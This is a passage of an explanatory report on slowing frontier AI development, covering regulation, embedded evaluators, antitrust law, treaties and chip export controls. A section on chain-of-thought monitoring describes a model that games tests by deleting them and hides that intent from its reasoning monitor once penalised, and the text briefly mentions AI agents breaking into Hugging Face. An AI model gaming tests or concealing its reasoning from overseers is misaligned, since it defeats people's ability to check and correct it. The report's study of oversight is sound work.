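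This is one reason Amodei wants legislation. His second essay lists the waiting period among five principles for companies at or near the frontier. He would require risk assessments, tests and audits by government agencies or organisations they license, and evaluators with the same access as employees. Authorities could also block the training or use of a model whose safeguards are inadequate for its abilities. He wants a federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to excuse a company that carelessly causes harm.

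thezvi supports most of this but doubts that companies would keep to the spirit of risk reports. He cites Anthropic itself, which wrote one document to satisfy California's law and keeps another as its actual policy. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes the opposite complaint. According to Freedom Bunker, he thinks the plan relies entirely on the regulator, and that rules for companies with "armies of lawyers" would let those companies shut others out.

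### Leaving a model's reasoning alone

Developers already practice one form of restraint without a formal agreement. When a modern model works on a hard problem, it usually writes out its reasoning first, which researchers call its *chain of thought*. Developers have a second model read this text and flag signs of cheating or deceit. The norm is not to reward or punish a model in training for what it writes there.

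A programming task illustrates the reason. A developer rewards a model for code that passes a set of tests. The model writes in its reasoning that it could delete the tests it fails, and the monitor flags this. If the developer deducts points whenever the reasoning mentions deleting tests, the model can avoid the penalty by leaving the tests alone or by deleting them without mentioning it, and it gets the same score either way. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers reported an experiment of this kind, in which a model trained hard against suspicious reasoning kept cheating and stopped revealing its intention.

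Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and universities later recommended that developers preserve the ability to read models' reasoning, but nobody signed a binding promise. Developers have also departed from the norm. In January 2025, before the recommendation, the Chinese developer DeepSeek described rewarding a model for keeping its reasoning in one language, which puts mild pressure on the text. Anthropic has since admitted that technical mistakes exposed some models' reasoning to the scoring process during training.

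This norm should be easier to keep than a delay. A company that breaks it damages its own ability to catch a misbehaving model, and its rivals lose very little. In terms of the two-developer game, the reward for defecting is small. That could change if developers found that training on the reasoning made models much better, or if they built models that reason without writing anything people can read. OpenAI's essay predicts that the main methods of checking alignment will deteriorate further as models improve, which is why Pachocki wants a successor to these monitors before anyone passes the limit.

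### Evaluators inside the company

An outsider can't verify any of these kinds of restraint from a finished product and has to see the company's records while it is building the model. Amodei presented *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside the company, as the key to this verification. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as writing that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims.

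| Restraint | What an evaluator would need to see | How a company could still avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying a training run | The original schedule and the records of the large computers | Setting a late date from the start and then announcing a delay |
| A limit on perplexity | The model's score on a secret test before later training | Worsening the score on purpose, or relying on later training |
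| A waiting period | Records of who used the new model and for what | Calling research on capabilities safety work |
| Not training on reasoning | The code that scores the model during training | Putting indirect pressure on the reasoning through other rewards |

In October Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to its internal tools, similar to what its own risk teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its findings without the company's approval. Anthropic can only require METR to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data, confidential legal advice and some details of how the company designs its models.

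Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. This makes it harder for the company to hide an embarrassing result by claiming it is secret. METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. Others, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. A middle group gets more information than they do and can publish without permission.

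Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell, a security specialist, thinks the comparison counts against the arrangement, because large banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with documents, and would judge the arrangement by whether their number grows as the models improve. Six people who can search the right records may be enough to check a waiting period or the rule on reasoning, but they would struggle to review every experiment that a company labels as safety work.

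Evaluators also have to persuade people who can't see the evidence they saw. METR's report on the speed of Anthropic's progress, which it began before the embedded scheme, was published with many passages removed. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what was driving the acceleration could show others how to go faster. He may be right, but the public then has to trust both organisations on the details.

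*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also promised to admit evaluators, and that Altman said the company doesn't need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before acting on safety. thezvi welcomes both companies' commitments but says that neither has given the full access it promised, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property. The White House Accord provides for outside auditors at the other signatories but doesn't require them to work inside the companies.

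METR's staff can publish what they find, but they can't order Anthropic to postpone a training run, and Anthropic chose them and can end the arrangement. A bank examiner, by contrast, is backed by a regulator that can fine the bank or restrict its business. Amodei's proposed law would let government authorities block a run. Until a legislature passes something like it, an evaluator who discovers that a company has broken its own waiting period can tell the public but can't force the company to wait.

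## Competition law and agreements to slow down

Anthropic could postpone a training run on its own, but if it agreed with OpenAI and Google that all three would wait until January, the companies might be breaking the law. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, bars rivals from agreeing on what to charge, how much to produce or how hard to compete. An agreement to slow down AI research can look very much like one of these agreements.

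### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Almost every contract restrains somebody, so the courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. Anyone who sues under Section 1 must show that the companies made an agreement and that it restrained competition unreasonably.

Companies can make an agreement under competition law without signing anything, as long as they knowingly commit themselves to a common plan. Copying a rival is legal. If one petrol station raises its price and the station across the road follows, they haven't made an agreement. But in the 1930s the manager of two Texan cinema chains wrote to eight film distributors, demanding among other things that they make cheaper cinemas charge more. Each letter named all eight, so every distributor knew that the others had received it. They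 largely complied, and in 1939 the US Supreme Court decided that they had conspired, even though there was no proof that they had talked to one another.

Judges condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, or *per se*, whatever their motive or effect, mainly agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. They assess most others under the *rule of reason*. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement seriously harmed competition. The companies must then show that it also helped competition, for example by making a better product possible. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit. A plaintiff would call an agreed pause in AI training a limit on output, and the companies would call it a safety standard, so the two sides would first argue about which test applies.

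The closest American precedent is a 1969 case in which the US government accused the big American carmakers of having agreed since the 1950s not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting anything, so no court ruled on whether such an agreement was illegal per se. The alleged agreement held back a technology that protected the public, whereas one between AI companies would hold back a technology that might endanger it, but both involve rivals agreeing to develop something more slowly.

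Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their loss, and any one of the companies may have to pay the whole sum. If an illegal slowdown cost 10 million subscribers $1 a month each for a year, the loss would be $120 million and the damages $360 million. This changes the assurance game described earlier, in which holding back together was worth 10 to each developer and a developer had to be two-thirds sure that its rival would also hold back. If the risk of being sued lowers that value to 9, the developer has to be 80 per cent sure, and if it lowers it to 8, the developer has to be certain. The penalty falls on companies that keep the agreement, not on a company that refuses to join.

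### The suit over the September essay

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, four people sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also known as xAI) in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all other paying subscribers in the United States. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* places them in Florida and California.

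The plaintiffs say the companies made their agreement largely in public on 12 September. Amodei published his essay that day, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis each responded in agreement. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) adds that the complaint traces the plan back to the July statement by employees of the leading companies. The claimed harm is that slower progress makes a paid subscription worth less.

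The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also don't mind the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object to rivals agreeing privately to slow down. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes the complaint's claim that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also bases his case partly on the danger of AI, arguing that it could kill everyone if self-serving agreements between companies decide how safe it is.

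By early December nobody had reported a ruling, so the claims remain untested. The first hurdle is usually a motion to dismiss, in which the judge assumes that the facts the plaintiffs allege are true and decides whether they plausibly suggest an illegal agreement. Several judges ruled on that question this year in cases involving other industries.

In August a judge in Massachusetts let a case against 32 private colleges go ahead. The plaintiffs say the colleges agreed not to compete for students one of them had already admitted through Early Decision. National Law Review's *Federal Court Allows Antitrust Class Action Challenging Early Decision Practices to Proceed* reports that the judge treated the colleges' joint statement as direct evidence of an agreement. She also let the claim proceed against colleges that hadn't joined the statement, because they had behaved in the same way.

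In September a judice in Illinois also let a lawsuit go ahead from buyers of cardboard, who say that manufacturers raised prices together in at least seven rounds. According to A&O Shearman's *District Court Denies Cardboard-Makers’ Motion To Dismiss In Price-Fixing Class Action* (2026), she was struck by how close together the companies announced their increases publicly and then put them into effect. One increase of $50 a ton took effect on the same day at several companies, after two and a half years without an increase. In the court that will hear the AI case, a judge recently allowed a claim that three makers of memory chips had conspired to restrict supply (LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit Against Samsung, SK Hynix* (2026)).

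By contrast, a New York judge dismissed price-fixing claims about concrete additives. The plaintiffs had evidence that executives of French companies had talked to one another, but the judge found nothing to show that the companies' American branches had joined in or raised prices together. A&O Shearman's *Southern District Of New York Dismisses Price-Fixing Claims* (2026) notes that he had already given the plaintiffs one chance to improve their complaint.

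The AI companies' statements resemble the cardboard makers' announcements, since four rivals spoke within a day. But the cardboard makers then raised their prices, while the AI companies haven't slowed down together. Anthropic told investors that its call to pace the frontier did not describe its own plans. An agreement can be illegal even if nobody carries it out, but subscribers who want damages must show that it harmed them. They would have a much stronger case if the companies accepted OpenAI's proposal for a common limit and then stopped training when they reached it.

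Stan (2026) points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the suit now includes Amodei's remark about needing a waiver and Altman's reply that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Amodei's remark could help either side, because it suggests both that he knew an agreement on pace would be legally risky and that he didn't think he had made one yet.

### Engineers who would not talk about price

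The companies' natural defence is that a race would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the society argued that bidding on price would lead engineers to do cheap, careless work and put the public at risk.

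Without asking whether this was true, the Court held that the rule of reason "does not support a defense based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". Congress had decided in favour of competition when it passed the Sherman Act, and an industry that thought itself a special case should ask Congress for an exemption. The Court also refused to make an exception for dangerous goods and services, because nearly every industry could claim one.

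The plaintiffs' sentence about competition being "too dangerous" nearly paraphrases this ruling. The AI companies can't avoid it just by saying that bystanders are at risk, since a badly designed bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. The larger scale of the possible disaster doesn't help them much either. *AI & Antitrust* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) quotes an unnamed antitrust expert who thinks the case arguably bars judges and agencies from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition at all. The expert fears that if safety counts, any other social goal could count too.

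The comparison is weaker in two respects. The Court reasoned that clients who are free to choose will weigh safety and quality as well as price. But a ChatGPT subscriber's choice can't protect anyone if a rival's unreleased model breaks out of a test and attacks other people's computers. The engineers' ban also applied to every project, however simple, whereas AI companies could agree on a limit that lasted only until monitoring passed a stated test.

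The more promising defence is to argue that an agreement helps competition, rather than that competition is harmful. If companies agree on how to test models for hacking ability, for example, customers can compare models more easily and will trust them more. The same argument could cover shared security rules and warnings about incidents. It is much harder to make for a ceiling on how good a model may be, such as a shared limit on perplexity, because the ceiling works by keeping better products off the market. The 1978 case therefore threatens such a ceiling far more than it threatens shared evaluation.

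### The European rule

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between companies that restrict competition, and its list of examples includes agreements that limit or control "technical development". The ban also covers agreements made outside the EU if they affect the European market. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

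The Commission has already used the rule against a technical slowdown. In 2021 it fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million in total for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, even though the three companies had not fixed any prices. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the scheme.

Article 101 also has a written exemption, which an agreement must meet four conditions to use:

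- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- It contains no restriction that the benefit doesn't require.
- It doesn't let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

Companies judge for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption, and have to prove it if somebody challenges them. The exemption gives them more room to argue about safety than American law does, because a lower risk of disaster would benefit their customers along with everyone else. They would still have to persuade the Commission that slower development counts as progress.

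The fourth condition is difficult for any effective slowdown to meet. If only two of eight developers agree to slow down, plenty of competition remains, but the other six can overtake them. Including all eight prevents this, but makes the agreement harder to exempt. The companies could argue that they would still compete on price, reliability and everything else below the limit, which is reasonable if the limit is narrow.

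### Lawful ways to hold back

Under competition law, a company can safely decide alone to delay a model and explain its reasons in public. It has to be more careful about promising to slow down if its rivals do the same. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, of using a public call with investors to invite its only rival to end a price war. Valassis settled. The FTC can act against such an invitation even if the rival never accepts, though private plaintiffs can't. Conditional commitments could solve the developers' problem of trust, but they are therefore among the riskier promises developers can make to one another.

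Rivals can also work through a standards body. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* relays a report that the three companies are setting one up, and that Altman told staff the body shouldn't depend on the US government to lead it. Courts usually judge standards by the rule of reason if the process is fair. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, pipe for electrical wiring, packed a fire-safety association's meeting with some 230 new members to keep plastic conduit out of its code, saying that burning plastic gives off toxic fumes. They won the vote by 394 to 390 but later lost in the Supreme Court. An AI standards body made up only of frontier developers would invite the same suspicion that safety was a pretext for excluding competitors, so it would need outside experts and smaller companies with real votes.

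A standards body could also lower the antitrust risk of verification. If Anthropic and Google exchanged training schedules to check on each other, each would give a rival the kind of information that cartels share. An independent evaluator could see both schedules and report only whether each company had complied with the agreement.

Rivals may lobby together for a law, even one that would hurt competition, because the Supreme Court has protected joint petitions to government since 1961. Anthropic has written a bill of its own. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would require the largest developers to test their models and admit outside evaluators. The government could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model might soon cause a disaster, meaning losses above $1 billion or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.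 Below that threshold, developers could still train as fast as they liked. A legal limit on pace would solve the antitrust problem, since the companies would be obeying a law instead of agreeing among themselves.

Companies with a specific plan can ask the Justice Department for a *business review letter*, which says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. Most of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce preferred this kind of guidance to an antitrust exemption, and one asked for prompt replies. A letter is useful, but the department can later change its mind, and customers such as ChatGPT subscribers can still sue.

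### Whether to wait for a waiver

Amodei wrote in September that the government need not take part in talks between the companies but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been talking to Anthropic and Google for several weeks, and compared this with airlines cooperating on safety (NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*).

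Amodei and Altman disagree less than it seems, because they had different discussions in mind. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes Amodei's waiver as permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, the talks Lehane described appear to have been about safety cooperation, not a general slowdown. Altman is probably right about sharing warnings and test methods, since antitrust experts cited in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* note that the American authorities have already said companies may share information about cybersecurity. Amodei is right to be cautious about limits on pace, and that caution applies more to OpenAI's own proposal for common limits than to its safety talks.

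The waiver has powerful opponents. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the two together could protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, made a similar complaint. According to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026), AI companies had by October asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond permission for certain conversations.

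Even a sympathetic FTC couldn't give Amodei all the protection he needs, because private plaintiffs could still sue, and only a statute can stop them. Congress could model one on the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored for national defence. Federal officials used it in 2020 to let suppliers of medical equipment coordinate during the pandemic. But the Act requires close official supervision, whereas Amodei thought the government did not need to be present.

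Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed something narrower, an exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Bloomberg's source said in September that the annual defence bill now included it. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, wrote that senators had secured it earlier in the year, before further negotiations. As reported, the exemption covers sharing information and doesn't mention agreeing on a pace. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but thinks divided government makes the timing uncertain.

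The White House Accord gives companies that meet under it no additional protection from antitrust law. Its commitments concern each company's own controls, auditor and board, and it has no legal force, so it can't suspend the Sherman Act. The signatories could probably compare audit methods or warn one another about an attack. If they agreed not to train larger models before a certain date, they would run the antitrust risk that Amodei wanted a waiver to remove. The presence of officials wouldn't protect them either. In 1940 oil companies told the Supreme Court that the government had known about and encouraged their scheme to prop up petrol prices, but the Court held that even tacit approval by officials gave them no immunity.

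## Treaties and export controls

If lawmakers agree on a clear limit, a government can impose it even where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google couldn't safely agree to it among themselves. The law covers every developer in the country, including those that would never sign a pledge. Unlike the members of a voluntary scheme, officials can demand records and search buildings to check compliance, and courts can fine companies or imprison managers.

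An American limit on training wouldn't bind DeepSeek in Hangzhou. Governments have two main ways to influence research beyond their borders. They can sign a treaty in which all of them accept the same limit, or one of them can use *export controls* to withhold something the others need. Governments in a treaty, much like rival companies, have to guess whether the others will keep their word, and no higher authority can force a great power to keep its own.

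### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and forbids its members to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons. Nearly every country has joined, but the treaty has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia has inherited the Soviet Union's veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the sponsors of the Biological Weapons Convention, and it violated the treaty from the beginning. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that worked openly on medicines and vaccines while secretly developing plague, smallpox and anthrax as weapons. Tens of thousands of people worked in the wider programme. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists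 found this plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

In the 1990s the members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a system of inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would fail to catch violators and would learn the secrets of American laboratories and drug companies.

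AI would give inspectors similar trouble. A fermenter that makes vaccine can also make a weapon, and the computers that run a chatbot can also train a forbidden model. A treaty that banned such training but didn't provide for inspections would restrain the countries that meant to keep it and give an advantage to any that didn't. The temptation to cheat would probably be greater than with biological weapons. The United States gave those up on its own in 1969 partly because its leaders saw little military use for them, but no large government thinks that about AI.

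### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five countries kept their nuclear weapons and promised to negotiate towards giving them up. The other members promised never to acquire any, and in return can get help with nuclear power. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that these other members keep their promise.

Nuclear inspection consists mostly of counting material. Nobody can make a nuclear bomb without highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to produce. Plant operators declare how much they hold, and inspectors check these declarations against their own measurements, seal containers and install cameras. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly what someone would need for a first bomb, and plans its inspections to detect the loss of that much in time.

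Counting nuclear material works only where inspectors know to look. Iraq, a member of the treaty, let them into its declared sites while it worked on a bomb elsewhere. The IAEA discovered this after the Gulf War of 1991. Since 1997 the agency has asked members to accept an additional protocol that lets inspectors visit more places and test surfaces for traces of enriched uranium. Punishment also has limits. Inspectors found in 1992 that North Korea's figures for plutonium were inconsistent. The country announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, tested a bomb in 2006, and hasn't disarmed despite years of UN sanctions.

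The treaty has still done better than many people expected. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. This is partly because the United States promised to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, which gave them less reason to build their own.

An AI treaty would also need something scarce to count, and advanced chips are the obvious candidate. The unequal nuclear bargain would be harder to copy. Most of the countries that agreed not to build nuclear weapons were years away from having any, but China is only months behind the United States in AI and would want a lot in return for staying behind.

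### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which set dated cuts in production. Every member of the UN has since joined, and the world has almost stopped making CFCs.

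The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. Members couldn't buy CFCs from them, and later couldn't sell them CFCs or buy their refrigerators. Suppose an outsider exports $100 million of refrigerators a year and would have to spend $30 million a year on other chemicals if it joined. If members buy 20 per cent of its refrigerators, staying out costs it $20 million a year, which is less than joining would. Once members buy more than 30 per cent, joining is cheaper. Each new member adds to that share, so staying out becomes more expensive for the remaining countries. Rich members also paid much of poorer members' costs and gave them an extra ten years to comply.

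Scientists can check compliance by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of the gas CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries claimed to have stopped making it. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted.

Restricting trade in chips could encourage countries to join an AI treaty, as restricting trade in refrigerators did for the Montreal Protocol. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan supply most of what a frontier data centre needs. If they sold it only to countries that accepted a common limit and inspections, other countries would have a reason to accept both. But AI developers have no substitute to sell in place of a better model, as chemical companies had for CFCs. Nor can anyone detect an illegal training run by sampling the air, as scientists can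 with CFC emissions.

| Treaty | Agreement | Coverage | Verification | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Bans weapons but allows defensive research | Nearly every country | No inspectors | Complaint to the Security Council, which a veto can block |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Five countries keep their weapons and the rest renounce them | All but a handful of countries | Inspectors count nuclear material | Sanctions, if the Security Council agrees |
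| Montreal Protocol | Dated cuts in listed chemicals | Every UN member | National reports and samples of the air | Loss of trade for outsiders |

### What inspectors could find in a data centre

AI inspectors could begin by recording chips at the factory and following each one to its buyer, because TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Governments have already taken some steps in this direction. American officials have reportedly hidden trackers in some chip shipments, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose how many AI chips they import and how much power they use.

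Large training runs are also hard to hide. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in the Californian law, in 90 days. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at the precision developers normally use for training. At a sustained 40 per cent of that speed, the developer would need about 32,000 of them. With cooling, they would use about 45 megawatts, enough for more than 35,000 American homes. An electricity company would notice, and anyone with satellite pictures might too.

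Inspectors would also have to find out what the chips were doing. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could then compare the snapshots from a sample of chips with the developer's account of the training run. If a data centre secretly used 5 per cent of its chips for a forbidden model, inspectors who checked 60 chips at random would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of those chips. They would have no chance if the developer hid the training in a building they didn't know about, as Iraq did with its bomb programme. Inspectors would also need to find the millions of chips that companies have already bought and that nobody registered at the factory.

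Better training methods would make the inspectors' work harder every year. If methods improve threefold a year, after two years the developer could train an equally good model with a ninth of the chips, or about 3,600. These would need 5 megawatts, as much power as many ordinary businesses use. Governments would have to lower the threshold regularly, and each reduction would give them more buildings to inspect.

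The research ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would be much harder to verify than its ban on large training runs, because some research leaves almost nothing to inspect. A team looking for a more efficient method may need only a few dozen chips, and its result may fit on a page. A company can copy a finished model onto a portable drive. Training after pretraining often needs less computing power, and a limit on perplexity would also miss it.

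The American objection of 2001 would also apply here. An inspector who learned enough to verify an OpenAI training run might learn how to repeat it. Shavit suggested doing the detailed checks on computers that both sides trust, so that the model wouldn't have to leave their control. Nobody has yet tried such a system between hostile governments.

### AI diplomacy in 2026

No treaty limits how fast anyone may develop AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. China did not sign. The treaty takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council members, and too few had done so by the end of 2025. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It exempts national defence and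 most research on systems that aren't yet available for use, so a company could train almost any model without breaching it.

The United States and China have made less formal arrangements. In September 2026 President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two sides would meet by November. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers.

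Neither statement defines "incident". The investor Stephen Wu, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether the word covers a stolen model, a break-in by AI or a market crash, and who will be at each end of the hotline. The hotline could still help if American AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher whom The Straits Times also quotes, says it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that it hadn't ordered an attack. A hotline would make that conversation easier, but it wouldn't slow anyone's research.

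Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's state news agency reported that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement on military decisions. Trump later told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards. Asked what those were, he said they hadn't gone into definitions, according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. The two governments therefore have not yet defined a limit that either could violate.

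Trump has also refused to slow American development. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI and promised not to let it happen, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. He conceded that the technology had some bad elements and needed careful handling, but he rejected the slower pace that the July statement by AI companies' employees had asked his government to make possible.

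Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in America's lead makes him more willing to talk to China about AI. But Chan thinks a treaty modeled on arms control is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

Britain hopes to achieve more through the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Britain takes over the group's presidency from the United States this month. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants members to agree on a compact at their Manchester summit in November 2027, although he admits the world can't wait that long to act. He has cited a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the institute's view that "there is no reliable evidence" that current safety methods will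 be adequate for much more capable systems.

Britain's proposed compact would have four parts, according to Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي*. People would have to be able to intervene when a system departs from its goals, developers would have to disclose risks and incidents, independent experts would have to be able to evaluate developers' models, and governments would encourage beneficial uses and limit misuse. Britain doesn't propose to halt development, and so far no other country has signed up. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek this agreement before it introduces an AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. In the meantime, Google DeepMind, the largest AI developer in London, faces no British law written specifically for AI developers.

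Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead this effort but needs both the United States and China to take part. The G20 works by consensus, so Trump alone could block the compact. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, citing Politico, reports that officials have discussed starting with a "coalition of the willing". It predicts that Britain will open with private talks rather than a big announcement.

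The Montreal Protocol also began in 1987 without most of the world's countries, but its signatories included the main producers of CFCs. A coalition without the United States and China would contain very few frontier developers. Its members could still agree on tests and bar models that failed them from their markets. An excluded developer would lose some customers but could still train any model in its own country.

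### How the chip controls work

The United States has done far more to slow Chinese AI than American AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, decides which American technology people may sell abroad. Its rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American software or equipment, so TSMC has to follow them in Taiwan. If a sale needs a licence, the seller applies to the bureau, which normally refuses under a *presumption of denial* and weighs each application individually under *case-by-case review*.

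The bureau measures a chip by its *total processing performance* (TPP), which is roughly how many trillion operations it can do a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

The first controls, in October 2022, restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines for making them. A chip needed a licence only if it was powerful and had fast connections to other chips. Nvidia therefore made versions for China, the A800 and H800, with slower connections. DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended sales of these versions to China by judging chips mainly on processing power.

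The 2023 rule also covered any company, wherever located, with its headquarters or parent company in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Some exporters came to doubt that this still applied, but in May 2026 the bureau confirmed that it did, as CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

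In January 2025 the departing Biden administration announced a rule requiring a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) notes that the rule also covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, so the government would have controlled exports of the models themselves. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

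Trump then loosened the rules for some chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review for customers in China. The seller had to show that the sales wouldn't make American customers wait longer, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples of the chips. China could receive at most half as many of a given chip as American customers had received. Chinese companies' branches outside China still faced a presumption of denial, so under the written rules a Chinese company could get an H200 more easily in China than abroad.

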